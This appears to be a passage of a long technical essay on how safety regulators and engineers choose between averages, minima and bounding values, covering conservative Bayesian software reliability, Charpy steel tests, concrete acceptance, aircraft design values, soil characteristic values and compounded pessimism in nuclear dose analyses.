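The theorem covers a single uncertain failure probability, and Strigini and Wright show that it does not extend to some very common designs. One example is a protection system with two channels, either of which can shut the reactor down. If the channels fail independently given their failure probabilities, the probability that both fail on a demand is the product of those probabilities.

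Suppose that each channel has q = 0 or 0.02 with even odds, as before, and that the channels come from the same factory, so both are good or both are bad. An analyst who multiplies the means gets 0.01 × 0.01, or one failure in 10,000 demands. But the pair is bad half the time and then fails with probability 0.02 × 0.02, so the average is two in 10,000. Over 100 demands, multiplying the means gives an optimistic failure probability of about 1%, when the true figure is about 2%.

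Using the mean is again guaranteed to be conservative if only one of the channels has an uncertain failure probability. With two uncertain channels, Strigini and Wright find that this guarantee holds only for systems with less than roughly a 60% chance of survival, which excludes any protection system worth installing, so the analyst has to model how the two uncertainties are related.

### Average strength and average failure

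The averages discussed so far are of failure probabilities. Averaging an input to the calculation, such as strength, is much more dangerous.

Suppose the strengths of a batch of brackets are normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and each bracket has to carry a load of 50. The mean exceeds the load by 10, so the batch passes if we compare only the mean with the load. But the load is only one standard deviation below the mean, so 16% of the brackets will break. With the same mean, about 2% would break if the standard deviation were 5, and about 31% would if it were 20.

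Averaging the outcomes gives the right answer. If a broken bracket counts as 1 and a sound one as 0, the average is 0.16, which is the probability to use in the expected-harm sum. The mistake is to average the strengths first and then ask whether the average bracket would hold. Similarly, the expected-value argument does not justify using the mean toughness of 117 for the pressure vessel. The sum should use the probability that the steel at a crack has a toughness below 100, which was about one in eight under the normal distribution assumed earlier.

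Averaging an input is harmless when the outcome is proportional to it. A worker's dose from a spill is roughly proportional to the activity of the liquid, so the mean activity gives the mean dose. This stops being true at a cliff edge, such as the point where the liquid starts to heat itself.

British nuclear safety cases use both kinds of number, and the difference between inputs and outcomes explains much of the choice between them. In design basis analysis, engineers take a set of faults that the plant must withstand and check that its safety systems would cope with each one. They use conservative inputs because they are comparing something like strength with something like load. In probabilistic analysis, they use best estimates to add up the risk from all the faults they can identify, including cases where the safety systems fail. ONR's preference for best-estimate figures when considering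 a facility's overall risk applies to this second kind of analysis.

Neither analysis can replace the other. A plant might withstand every design basis fault and still have too high a total risk, because many individually tolerable risks add up. It might also have a low total risk but rely on a barrier with so little margin that it could fail if the best estimate is slightly wrong.

### What a 99% bound leaves out

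Strigini and Wright point out that requiring a system to fail on at most one demand in 100,000 can mean either that the mean failure probability must be below 10^-5 or that the assessor must have high confidence that the true value is. Zero-failure testing gives the second kind of result, but it doesn't show how high the failure probability could be if it is above that bound.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out how much this matters. Suppose that an assessor is confident, with doubt x, that the failure probability is no higher than y. For 99% confidence in 10^-3, x is 0.01 and y is 0.001. The assessor has said nothing else, so the most pessimistic reading is that the failure probability is exactly y if the claim is right and 1 if it is wrong. The chance of failure on the next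 demand is then

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

With these numbers the result is 0.01099, or about one failure in ninety demands. The assessor is 99% confident of at most one failure per thousand demands, but can safely use only the one-in-ninety figure in a calculation for the wider plant.

The formula is symmetric in x and y, so a small doubt about the claim adds as much to the worst case as an equally small claimed failure probability. An assessor who wants to use 10^-3 with certainty could start from a claim of 10^-4, but would need 99.91% confidence in it. Strengthening the claim without reducing the doubt achieves very little. At 99% confidence, even a claim of 10^-9 gives a worst case of about 10^-2.

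Bishop and colleagues heard engineers involved in the licensing of Sizewell B argue, roughly, that because they were fairly sure of 10^-4, they could treat 10^-3 as true. The formula shows when this reasoning is justified, and that without test evidence it requires implausibly high confidence.

An obvious objection is that nobody believes the system would fail on every demand if the claim turned out to be wrong. An assessor can meet this with a fallback claim, a weaker bound that should hold even if the main one does not. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, takes an aircraft with a claimed accident probability of 10^-9 per flight, 99% confidence in that claim, and a fallback of 10^-3. The worst-case risk on the next flight is

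0.99 × 10^-9 + 0.01 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-5

This is a thousand times better than the result with no fallback, but ten thousand times worse than the headline claim. Nearly all the risk comes from the second term. Strigini's (2025) workshop slides, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, give another hypothetical case, in which 90% of certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 10^-7 per flight and 10% have 10^-2. A passenger who knows nothing more about a new model accepts a risk of up to about 10^-3 per flight.

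These confidence levels are invented, and real ones are hard to establish. But official safety claims are sometimes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a recent example. They argue that evidence for even a modest fallback can improve the early bound, so regulators have good reason to want that evidence even though it would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain.

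### Conservative Bayesian inference

The other remedy is evidence of successful operation. Bayesian inference treats confidence as a probability that changes with evidence. The assessor begins with a prior, which gives a probability to every possible value of q. After n passes, the assessor multiplies each probability by (1 − q)^n and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

The prior is the weak point, because hardly any expert can justify a probability for every value of q. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires only a few statements about q, such as 99% confidence that it is below 0.0005. The analyst considers every prior that fits these statements, updates each on the test results, and reports the most pessimistic answer.

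| Failure-free demands | Worst-case failure probability, from 90% prior confidence in 0.0005 | The same, from 99% prior confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00057 |
| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00054 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 |

The first few passes make the most difference because they rule out the worst possibilities. Before any tests, the worst prior puts the doubtful 1% at q = 1, but a system that always fails cannot pass even once. After fifty passes, the worst place for the doubtful 1% is about one failure in fifty demands, because a much higher failure rate would make fifty passes unlikely and a much lower one would raise the mean less. For the earlier claim of 99% confidence in 10^-3, fifty passes reduce the worst-case mean from 0.011 to about 0.0011.

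Those fifty passes have to be new evidence. If the 99% confidence came from several thousand tests, the analyst cannot count those tests again. The usual conditions for zero-failure testing also apply.

The figures in the table never fall below 0.0005, however many tests the system passes, because the worst prior puts all of the assessor's confidence at that value. If the assessor can also justify a prior probability of 50% that the software has no relevant fault at all, the worst case after 1,000 passes falls from 0.00050 to 0.00019. Bishop and colleagues think that experts would find such a statement easier to support than a very small but non-zero failure probability, at least for simple, formally verified software.

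Until recently, researchers had mostly solved these problems one special case at a time. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for any number of prior statements and any mixture of passes and failures. They compare it with an ordinary Bayesian calculation whose uniform prior makes every value of q from 0 to 1 equally likely. With that prior, 4,602 passes give a 99% chance that the software will handle its next 46 demands correctly.

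Salako and Muhammad then keep only the uniform prior's probabilities that q is below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, or above one in 10,000. Under the worst prior that fits these probabilities, the same claim requires 46,861 passes, about ten times as many. This prior puts nearly all the initial probability at a q of about 0.00024. A system with that q just misses the 99% target over 46 demands but can still pass many tests.

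The tenfold increase depends on the assessor's prior, so it won't apply to every cautious assessment. The uniform prior gives q only a one in 10,000 chance of being below 10^-4, so an assessor who uses it starts with almost no confidence in the software. The assessor in the table starts with 99% confidence in 0.0005 and gets close to that figure after fifty tests. Much of the support for the conclusion therefore comes from the prior confidence, which an operator has to defend as carefully as the test results.

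One failure also raises the total number of demands from 4,602 to 9,229 with the uniform prior, and from 46,861 to 52,320 with the conservative one. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that, after a fault is repaired, it is more conservative to keep the failure on the record and assume the repair changed nothing than to start testing again from scratch. If the assessor has divided the possible values of q into only two ranges, a single failure reduces the guaranteed chance of future success to zero, and no number of later passes can raise it. Salako and Muhammad defend this result by arguing that the assessor's evidence is too weak to exclude the worst case.

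Bishop and colleagues also stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. They recommend finding the worst prior for the quantity of interest, and advise against putting the worst-case mean for a single demand into the theorem about averages. In the earlier example of 99% confidence in 10^-3 before any tests, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is 0.011. The theorem then gives a survival probability of at least 0.989^100, or about 33%, over 100 demands, which is safe but far too low. In the direct worst case, the system certainly fails if the claim is wrong and has q = 0.001 if it is right, so the survival probability is 0.99 × 0.999^100, or 90%.

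All these calculations assume that the tests are independent. A self-driving car that meets a sudden change in conditions may make several mistakes in a row, and its successes may come in runs too. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the method to assessors who doubt independence. They find that testing is futile without enough prior confidence in the system, because a long run of favourable results will eventually lower the assessor's confidence that the system is reliable enough. In some of their scenarios, a record with no failures gives less confidence than a record with some, presumably because an assessor would also expect an unbroken run of successes from a system whose results cluster.

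A new system may not need a bound for its whole service life on the first day. The worst-case risk falls slowly as the system operates safely. In an example from *How to reason about Risk* that starts with 80% confidence in an accident probability of 10^-5, it takes 1,000 accident-free demands to support a bound of 10^-4. Rushby, in *Indefeasible Assurance*, uses an argument by Strigini and Povyakalo to explain how aircraft certification can work even though the risk falls so slowly. Only a few aircraft of a new type enter service at first, so the flight tests need to support only the first six months or so, whereas certifying the type for 100 million hours at the outset would seem to require 10 million hours of flight. Safe operation in those months then supports the next six with a larger fleet. If a fault appears, the regulator can ground the aircraft until the manufacturer has fixed it.

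## When regulators ask for an average, a minimum or both

Most manufacturers follow a standard that specifies which statistic must meet the limit and often how many specimens to test. Some standards use an average and others a percentile, while those for steel and concrete combine an average with a minimum.

| Material or system | Number that has to meet the limit | Tests | Failure it guards against |
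|---|---|---|---|
| Steel under impact | Average, plus a floor for each result | 3 | A brittle batch, or a brittle patch in a good one |
| Concrete deliveries | Running average, plus a floor for each test | 3 at a time, throughout the job | A mix that is getting weaker, or one bad delivery |
| Aircraft part that carries its load alone | Strength that 99% of the material exceeds, with 95% confidence | Not fixed | Loss of the structure through one weak part |
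| Aircraft parts that share a load | Strength that 90% of the material exceeds, with 95% confidence | Not fixed | Several weak parts together |
| Reactor losing its coolant (simulated) | Result that covers 95% of outcomes, with 95% confidence | Often 59 runs | Overheated fuel |
| Soil | Cautious estimate of the mean, or a low percentile | Not fixed | A slide through a large volume, or failure at a weak spot |

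### Two steel plates

A Charpy test measures how much energy steel absorbs as it breaks. A laboratory cuts a notch in a bar 55 mm long and 10 mm square, rests the bar against two supports and hits it from the other side with a pendulum. The lower the pendulum swings afterwards, the more energy the steel absorbed. Laboratories conventionally break three specimens at each temperature and average the results, according to *Impact testing*, a guide for welding engineers.

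European steel standards add two conditions. Only one of the three results may be below the specified energy, and that one must still reach 70% of it. (Some American specifications use two-thirds.) If the specified energy is 60 joules (J), the floor is therefore 42 J. Two invented plates show the effect:

| Plate | Results (J) | Average | Lowest | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70, 65, 45 | 60 | 45 | Passes |
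| B | 80, 70, 36 | 62 | 36 | Fails |

Plate B has the higher average and two of the three best results, but it fails because of the 36. As in the pressure vessel, tough steel elsewhere may not protect a brittle spot. The low result may also indicate a cliff edge. Many steels change from tough to brittle over a fairly narrow temperature range, where neighbouring specimens can break either way. Slightly colder weather might then make the whole plate as brittle as its worst specimen.

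The average or the floor alone would let bad steel through. Plate B would pass on its average, and a plate with three results of 43 would pass on the floor although its average is far too low. The limit of one result below 60 also rejects a plate with results of 90, 50 and 45, which meets both the average and the floor.

With only three specimens, the minimum is still a weak test. If 8% of the plate is below 42 J, there is a 78% chance (0.92³) that all three specimens meet the minimum.

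If a plate fails, the producer may break three more specimens, but further conditions then apply to all six. The producer therefore cannot replace a bad set of results with a better one.

Standards do not always state whether a minimum applies to the average or to each result. In *EN 10213 Impact testing*, an engineer posting as bruv asked about a 2003 standard for steel castings that specified only "40J min". His example results were 37, 48 and 47 J. They pass if the minimum applies to the average, which is 44 J, and fail if it applies to each specimen.

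### Concrete below its specified strength

The American Concrete Institute's building code, ACI 318-19, sets two criteria for concrete strength, which ACI's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain. The average of any three consecutive tests has to reach the specified strength, and no single test may be more than 500 pounds per square inch (psi), or 3.5 MPa, below it. For concrete specified above 5,000 psi, the allowance is 10% of the specified strength. If the code required every test to reach the specified strength, contractors who tested more would fail more often, as with the lowest-result rules for steel.

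Even a single concrete test is the average result from at least two large cylinders or three small ones. This is reasonable because results from the same concrete differ mostly because of how people made, stored and crushed the cylinders, so averaging reduces measurement error without hiding a weak delivery.

NRMCA's *Acceptance Testing*, from the American trade association for ready-mixed concrete, calls for an investigation of the concrete represented by a test below the floor. If only the running average is low, the association's training slides (NRMCA) call for the producer to increase the strength. The average is therefore mainly used to check the plant's production, while the floor is used to check the concrete in the building.

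Which criterion is harder to meet depends on the scatter. UFGS, a set of US government construction specifications, gives two formulas for the average strength that a plant should aim for, where f is the specified strength and s is the standard deviation of the plant's past tests, both in psi:

f + 1.34s and f + 2.33s − 500

The plant has to use the higher result. Each formula leaves about a 1% chance of failure if the test results follow a normal distribution. Only 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so under the second formula a single test has a 1% chance of falling below the floor. The standard deviation of an average of three tests is smaller by a factor of √3, so the corresponding multiplier is 2.33/√3, or about 1.34.

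For concrete with a specified strength of 4,000 psi, a consistent plant with a standard deviation of 300 psi has to aim for 4,402 psi, because the requirement on the average is the stricter one. An erratic plant with a standard deviation of 700 psi has to aim for 5,131 psi, because the minimum is stricter. The two formulas agree at a standard deviation of about 505 psi. Above that, a producer can save more money by making its concrete more consistent than it could under an average requirement alone.

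The specification also sets a lower target for plants with more past tests. A plant with 15 past tests has to multiply its standard deviation by 1.16, and the factor falls to 1.00 at 30 tests. For the erratic plant, having 15 tests instead of 30 raises the target from 5,131 to 5,392.

At the lower standard deviations, a plant that just meets its target will have about 9% of its individual tests below the specified strength. The American Society of Concrete Contractors (ASCC) confirms that the code allows such results. NRMCA (2021) notes that compliant concrete will still fail the acceptance criteria about once in 100 tests through normal variability. A project with 200 tests would therefore have about two such failures.

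### One aircraft part or several

In US airworthiness rules for large aircraft, a material's design value is the strength that engineers may assume in their calculations. The rules require this value to be low enough for nearly all of the material to exceed it, but they set no minimum for average strength. eCFR's *Material strength properties and material design values* requires 99% of the material to be stronger than the design value, with 95% confidence, if a single member carries the load and its failure would make the component lose its structural integrity. If other members could safely take over the load, the requirement falls to 90%, also with 95% confidence.

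These are tolerance bounds. If the ten toughness results from the pressure vessel were strengths, the design value would be 82 under the looser requirement, for shared loads, and 59 under the stricter one, for a single member. To use the lowest result as the design value by Wilks's method, a manufacturer would need 29 specimens for shared loads and 299 for a single member.

The difference between 99% and 90% makes sense if a disaster requires two weak members. If each has a 10% chance of being below its design value, and they are independent, there is a 1% chance that both are. This is the same as the stricter rule allows for one member. (It may not be how the regulators arrived at 90%, and two members from the same weak batch would not be independent.)

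The regulation has included the percentages only since 1990. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *Revised Requirement for Material Strength Properties and Design Values for Transport Airplanes* (2002) explains that manufacturers previously had to use "A" or "B" values from military handbooks unless the FAA approved others. The 1990 amendment specified probabilities and confidence levels but left the statistical method open. The British rule for gliders, CAA's *CS 22.613 Material strength properties and design values*, requires the probability of an understrength structure to be "extremely remote" but gives no percentage, which leaves more for the manufacturer and regulator to dispute.

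The reactor practice of 95% coverage with 95% confidence is not necessarily more lenient than the 99% for a single aircraft member, because neither percentage is the probability of a disaster. An aircraft part slightly weaker than its design value will break only under an exceptionally heavy load, and the reactor simulations start with the coolant already escaping. If the chance of such a leak were one in 10,000 a year (an invented figure), and 5% of leaks overheated the fuel, the annual chance of overheating would be one in 200,000. A regulator comparing the two rules has to include how often the dangerous situation arises.

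Aviation does use averages for stiffness. The FAA's *Material Strength Properties and Material Design Values* (2003), the guidance on the rule, says that engineers use typical values for moduli, which measure stiffness. The timber standard from CEN, the European standards body, similarly allows a 5th percentile for strength and a mean for stiffness. One reason is that a beam's sag depends on the stiffness along its whole length, so soft and stiff places partly cancel out. Another is that stiffer members carry more of the load, so assuming low stiffness everywhere is not necessarily conservative. A slender column is an exception. It buckles at a load proportional to its stiffness, so a low value is the cautious choice.

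### The mean strength of a hillside

Eurocode 7, the European standard for foundations and slopes, uses different statistics for different kinds of failure. JRC (2025), a guide to the new edition from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, quotes the clauses. The designer uses an average if local variation in the ground makes little difference to the failure, but a low value if the failure is sensitive to that variation, or a high one where extra strength would do harm. A landslide has to break through a lot of soil at once, so strong patches along the slip surface can make up for weak ones, which does not happen when a single brittle spot starts a crack.

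Both values are cautious. The average is a 95% confidence bound on the mean, and the low value is the 5th percentile. Länsivaara, Phoon and Ching (2021), in *What is a characteristic value for soils?*, give the usual formulas, which for n tests with standard deviation s can be written as

cautious mean = mean − t × s/√n

low value = mean − t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where t comes from Student's t distribution. Suppose that ten tests of a clay give a mean strength of 100 kilopascals (kPa) and a standard deviation of 30. With t = 1.83, the cautious mean is 83 and the low value is 42. A designer checking a large slope can therefore count on about twice as much strength as a designer checking a local failure in the same clay.

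The low value is the strength that one further point in the ground should exceed with 95% confidence. This is a weaker claim than a 95/95 tolerance bound, which would be 13 kPa here. So "a 5th percentile" is nearly as ambiguous as "a lower bound" unless the standard also gives the formula.

To choose between the mean and the low value, JRC compares the size of the failure with the scale of fluctuation, the distance over which the soil's properties stay similar. Vertically this averages about 1.35 metres in published measurements. For a footing 4 metres wide, JRC recommends three different kinds of value:

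- A landslide that carries away the whole footing would involve a great depth of soil, so the designer uses the mean.
- Sliding along the base involves a layer much thinner than a metre, which might be weak throughout, so the designer uses the low value.
- If the soil gives way beneath the footing, the failure reaches more than 6 metres down. The designer uses a value between the other two, an option that JRC adds because the standard does not include it.

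At 6 metres, the failure passes through four or five roughly independent layers, so their average scatters about half as much as the value at a single point. That scatter is still too large to ignore, but it doesn't justify using the low value.

Länsivaara and colleagues think that even this approach can miss part of the mechanics. Soil fails along the surface where it is easiest to do so, so the average strength along that surface is lower than the average over the whole volume. The difference is larger when the surface can form in more places. A pile held up by friction can only slip along its own sides, whether or not the soil there is weak, so the ordinary formula for the mean works. A column of soil mixed with cement can break almost anywhere when compressed, so the designer has to deduct more. Based on simulations, Länsivaara and colleagues propose a formula with a larger deduction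 for less constrained failures, and they call the choice between "local" and "mean" failure artificial.

Engineers traditionally use judgement instead, and their judgements vary a lot. Länsivaara and colleagues describe a study in which more than a hundred engineers and geologists drew what they considered a characteristic line through the same penetration test results from a site in London. They broadly agreed about the upper clay, but their lines for the more scattered results below it varied widely. A standard that requires a "cautious estimate" without a formula will probably produce similar disagreements.

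### When to require a bounding value

Together, these rules favour a bounding value if one weak item is enough to cause failure, a cliff edge is near, nobody can explain the scatter, there are few samples, or the harm would be irreversible. Each condition has exceptions, which show what the regulator should examine more closely.

Under the weakest-item principle, when items depend on one another like the links of a chain, the weakest one sets the strength of the whole. If each of twenty links has a 1% chance of being too weak, the chain has an 18% chance of being too weak. The principle is harder to apply to concrete. A single weak column can bring down part of a building, yet the American code accepts some tests below the specified strength. This is defensible because the specified strength is above the point of collapse, and designers also apply safety factors to the loads and to the strength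 of the finished column. A test 300 psi below specification therefore uses up some of the margin without causing a failure. The principle applies fully only when "weak" means weak enough to fail, and the floor in the code is meant to keep single tests away from that point.

A nearby cliff edge justifies pessimism, but engineers may need to apply it to the test conditions instead of the statistic. Even the lowest result is not a bound if the tests missed the harmful conditions, as with the steel tested warm for a cold vessel. The FAA guidance requires manufacturers to allow for extremes of temperature and moisture, and gives the example of a control surface heated by the sun, the air and a black runway. The engineer can then apply the ordinary percentile to results that represent those conditions. According to JRC, designers should make a similar correction for clay at the bottom of an excavation,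 because it swells after the digging and becomes weaker than it was when it was tested.

### Scatter that comes from the measurements

Unexplained scatter is usually a reason to use the bad end of the range, because those results might be real. The strongest counter-argument, from engineers who predict how fast cracks grow in aircraft, is that scatter can also come from measurement error. They calculate the growth rate from the difference between successive measurements of a crack during a fatigue test, so small errors in length can cause large errors in the rate.

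Suppose a crack grows by exactly 1 mm every 10,000 load cycles, but the technician misreads one of the lengths by 0.4 mm:

| Load cycles | Measured length (mm) | Growth since last measurement (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | – |
| 10,000 | 11.0 | 1.0 |
| 20,000 | 12.4 | 1.4 |
| 30,000 | 13.0 | 0.6 |
| 40,000 | 14.0 | 1.0 |

The error makes one rate too high and the next too low, but the average is still correct. An analyst who takes the highest rate as a bound and applies it to the crack's whole life will predict growth from 10 to 20 mm in about 71,000 cycles instead of 100,000, though no crack in the test grew that fast.

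Pooling many tests makes the problem worse because each test adds a few outliers, which widen the band of combined results. AFGROW's *Use of Data and Data Scatter*, part of a handbook on designing aircraft to tolerate cracks, points out that these outliers do not represent the mean trend of any specimen. The upper edge of the band implies a high growth rate at every crack size, but the high rates occurred only occasionally. The real scatter in crack lives is much smaller than the band suggests.

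The AFGROW handbook says that an analyst who wants a conservative life estimate should fit a trend to each of four or more specimens and use the upper bound of those trends, rather than the overall mean. It finds that differences between specimens' mean trends are closely related to the scatter in their lives. If four specimens had average crack growth rates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2 mm per 10,000 cycles, the highest rate would give a life of about 83,000 cycles for 10 mm of growth.

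This seems right about the kind of scatter that matters, but four specimens are very few. If the "upper bound" is the fastest of four, it has only a 19% chance of covering 95% of specimens. An analyst who removes the measurement error by fitting trends still has to calculate a proper bound on the remaining scatter.

The argument also depends on knowing where the scatter comes from. The crack-growth engineers have a complete test record, which shows that a suspiciously high rate is often followed by a low one and that the outliers hardly affect the total growth. Plate B had no such check. A Charpy test destroys the specimen, so nobody can retest the one that gave 36, and treating that result as a measurement error would be a guess. Until someone finds evidence that the scatter comes from the test, it is safer to assume that it comes from the steel.

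### Few samples and irreversible harm

With few samples, the calculated bounds become very pessimistic. If the clay's mean and standard deviation were the same but came from only four tests, the cautious mean would fall from 83 to 65 kPa and the low value from 42 to 21 kPa. Länsivaara and colleagues suggest keeping the sample size close to ten, because the values drop rapidly with fewer samples.

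The hard case is a small sample of a familiar material. An engineer with four tests from a site may have hundreds from similar clay nearby, and it would be wasteful to ignore them. If those earlier results establish the scatter, the multiplier t falls to 1.645 and the cautious mean for four tests rises from 65 to 75. When there are too few data for statistics, Eurocode 7 lets the designer make a cautious estimate that draws on comparable experience. This seems sensible, but the result then depends on whether the other clay is comparable.

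Canada's highway bridge code accounts for limited knowledge by changing the safety factor instead of the statistic. Länsivaara and colleagues report that for shallow foundations, designers multiply the calculated resistance by 0.45 if their understanding of the site is low, 0.50 if it is typical and 0.60 if it is high. Developers therefore have a reason to pay for a thorough investigation, which can justify a third more load on the same foundation.

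A test of a complete structure is a particularly small sample. A wing that passes its load test may be made of stronger metal than the next wing. In 1970 the FAA began to require material correction factors when a manufacturer uses tests to prove flight structure with a single load path. The airworthiness rules do, however, allow higher design values under "premium selection", in which the manufacturer tests a specimen from each item before using it. This gives the manufacturer direct evidence about the item that will fly, so the strength of other items matters much less.

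Irreversible harm is perhaps the most intuitive reason for a bounding value, but it does not fully explain the aircraft rules. The required percentage falls from 99 to 90 when other members can carry a failed member's load, even though a fatal crash is just as irreversible. With several load paths, the failure of one member does not by itself cause a crash, and an inspector may find the damage before another member breaks.

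Engineers get a similar second chance with concrete. Laboratories normally test it 28 days after pouring, when the contractor may already have built on top of it, but probably before anyone has moved in. If a test is below the floor and calculations show that the structure may be significantly weaker, the engineer can have three cores drilled from the suspect area, as ACI's *Low-strength cylinder test results* describes. The concrete passes under the code if the cores average at least 85% of the specified strength and none is below 75%. For 4,000 psi concrete, the average must be at least 3,400 psi and the minimum 3,000 psi. If the cores fail too, the owner can still strengthen or replace the concrete before the building is in use.

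## What happens when pessimistic values are combined

The rules for steel, concrete and soil mostly apply to one measured quantity at a time, but safety analysts often multiply several. To estimate the dose from a fire in a waste store, an analyst might multiply the activity of the waste by the fraction that escapes into the air and the fraction that gets past the filters. If each of the three figures is ten times its best estimate, the calculated dose is 1,000 times the best estimate.

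Smaller exaggerations also compound. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) points out that doubling each of five factors multiplies the result by 32. The Safety Directors Forum lists twelve elements in calculating a public dose from an airborne release, including the weather and the amount of local food people eat. If the dose were proportional to each, doubling all twelve would multiply it by about 4,000. The same can happen in any comparison that involves several cautious figures, including one between an AI model's score and a capability threshold.

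The guide gives examples of what this leads to. One operator overestimated the dose rate from fuel on a ramp and installed an interlock to keep people out when radiation was high. When staff tested it by bringing fuel up the ramp, the door still opened, because the real dose rate was too low to trip the interlock. Another operator routinely calculated both a worst case and a best estimate for internal doses, and the two differed by a factor of about 200. A review found that even the best estimate contained many pessimistic assumptions and was conservative enough to use by itself.

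### Three inputs at their 95th percentiles

Quantities like these often follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values. Their logarithms follow a normal distribution. Multiplying quantities adds their logarithms, so the product of several independent lognormal quantities is also lognormal.

Suppose there are three independent inputs, and the logarithm of each has the same standard deviation, σ. The 95th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. An analyst who sets all three inputs at their 95th percentiles therefore puts the logarithm of the product 3 × 1.645σ above its median. But high values of one input will often coincide with low values of another, so the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of only √3 × σ. The result is therefore

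(3 × 1.645σ) / (√3 × σ) = 1.645√3 = 2.85

standard deviations above the median. About 99.8% of a normal distribution lies below that point, so the analyst has calculated the 99.8th percentile of the product, whatever the value of σ.

*Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (Finkel, 1989) used this result against critics who had exaggerated the effect. They reasoned that if each of five inputs has a 5% chance of being too low, the product has a 0.05^5 chance of being too low, or about 1 in 3 million. But that is the chance that all five inputs are too low at once, and the product can also be too low if one input is far too low and the other four are slightly too high. Finkel overstates the critics' error by comparing his figure for three inputs with theirs for five. For three inputs, their method gives 1 in 8,000 and the right answer is about 1 in 460. For five, the right answer is about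 1 in 8,500.

For three independent lognormal inputs, the result is furthest above the 95th percentile when the inputs have equal spread. If one input is much more uncertain than the others, it accounts for most of the uncertainty in the product, and the result is closer to the 95th percentile. The result is also closer if the inputs tend to be high together. Finkel gives the example of an analyst who overlooks one way a chemical reaches people, and so underestimates both the average concentration and the number of people exposed.

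In a long-tailed distribution, the 99.8th percentile can be far above the 95th. If each input's 95th percentile is ten times its median, the analyst's result is 1,000 times the median of the product, while the true 95th percentile of the product is 54 times that median.

### Ten thousand consignments of waste

Analysts can limit the problem by using less pessimistic values for some inputs. The Safety Directors Forum discusses the options for its 10,000 waste consignments, for which the analyst has plenty of data. The doses of 19 and 160 mSv in its hypothetical accident fit the 99th centile and the highest activity. Scaling them in proportion to activity gives the other two doses in this table.

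| Activity used in the calculation | GBq | Dose to a worker (mSv) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 90th centile | 2.0 | 11 |
| 99th centile | 3.4 | 19 |
| Highest to date | 29 | 160 |

The mean is the natural choice for routine doses, because a worker who handles many packages receives roughly the average dose per package. One operator thought it needed a robot to move packages out of a store, based on the package with the highest dose rate. The whole distribution showed that people could safely do the work by hand, so a security improvement could happen much sooner. According to the guide, the mean is harder to justify for accidents. An analyst can defend it if the rest of the calculation is conservative enough, but the average might rise as new waste arrives.

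Companies have also used the 90th and 99th centiles, which, unlike the highest activity, barely change when a new sample is more active than all the earlier ones. The 90th centile is more than six times the mean and will probably stay above the mean even if the waste becomes more active, but one consignment in ten will still exceed that centile. This matters because, in the table, only the highest activity takes the dose over the 20 mSv threshold for a fuller analysis, so an operator who uses any of the other three values might never do that analysis.

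To avoid this, the guide treats the most active 1% of the waste as a separate case. If the operator knows which containers these are, it can protect them with a measure that would be impractical for all 10,000. If it does not know, it can still allow for their rarity. If a crane drops a container once in 1,000 years, it will drop one of the most active 1% about once in 100,000 years, which may be rare enough to fall outside design basis analysis.

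According to the guide, the top 1% of consignments is likely to contribute less to the total risk than the other 99%, and its figures support this. A hundred average consignments contain 30 GBq in total. The nine between the 90th and 99th centiles contain at least 18 GBq, which leaves at most 12 GBq, or 40%, for the most active one. If every container is equally likely to be in an accident and the dose is proportional to activity, the top 1% accounts for less than half the risk. This would not hold if the most active waste were beyond a cliff edge.

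An operator could abuse the method by dividing the waste into so many classes that each accident looks too rare to analyse. The probabilistic analysis guards against this because it adds the classes back together.

### Pessimism about one or two inputs

When a calculation multiplies several inputs, the guide recommends using conservative values (at about the 95th percentile) for typically two of them and means for the rest. This recommendation is adapted from a 2014 bulletin that Kamiar Jamali wrote for the US National Nuclear Security Administration. The bulletin suggested using bounding values for one or two inputs when analysts cannot fully assess the uncertainties, and claimed that this "ensures" a result comparable to the true 95th percentile.

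*Achieving reasonable conservatism in nuclear safety analyses* (Jamali, 2015) proposes using the mean as the reasonably conservative value for an uncertain input. The mean of a lognormal quantity is its median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), so it rises as the uncertainty grows. If the inputs are independent, the product of their means is also the mean of their product, but the product of their 95th percentiles is not the 95th percentile of their product.

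The claim about one or two bounding values is easy to check for independent lognormal inputs. The last four columns of this table show values as multiples of the product's median.

| Number of inputs | 95th percentile of each input ÷ its median | True 95th percentile | One input bounded, the rest at their means | Two bounded, the rest at their means | All bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 8 |
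| 3 | 10 | 54 | 71 | 270 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 9.0 | 4.4 | 8.1 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,500 | 68,000 | 250,000 | 10 billion |

"Ensures" is too strong. With ten moderately uncertain inputs, bounding two of them works well, but bounding only one gives about half the true 95th percentile. With ten very uncertain inputs, both approaches give results that are far too high, because the product of the means alone is about twelve times the true 95th percentile. The rule is still much better than bounding every input. It presumably works best when the analyst bounds the most uncertain inputs, since a high value for a well-known quantity adds little protection.

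Louie, Bignell and colleagues at Sandia report that US analysts tend to use a handbook's bounding values for both the fraction of material that becomes airborne and the fraction fine enough to breathe in. The guide's rule allows only two bounding values, so these analysts would then have to use means for every other input.

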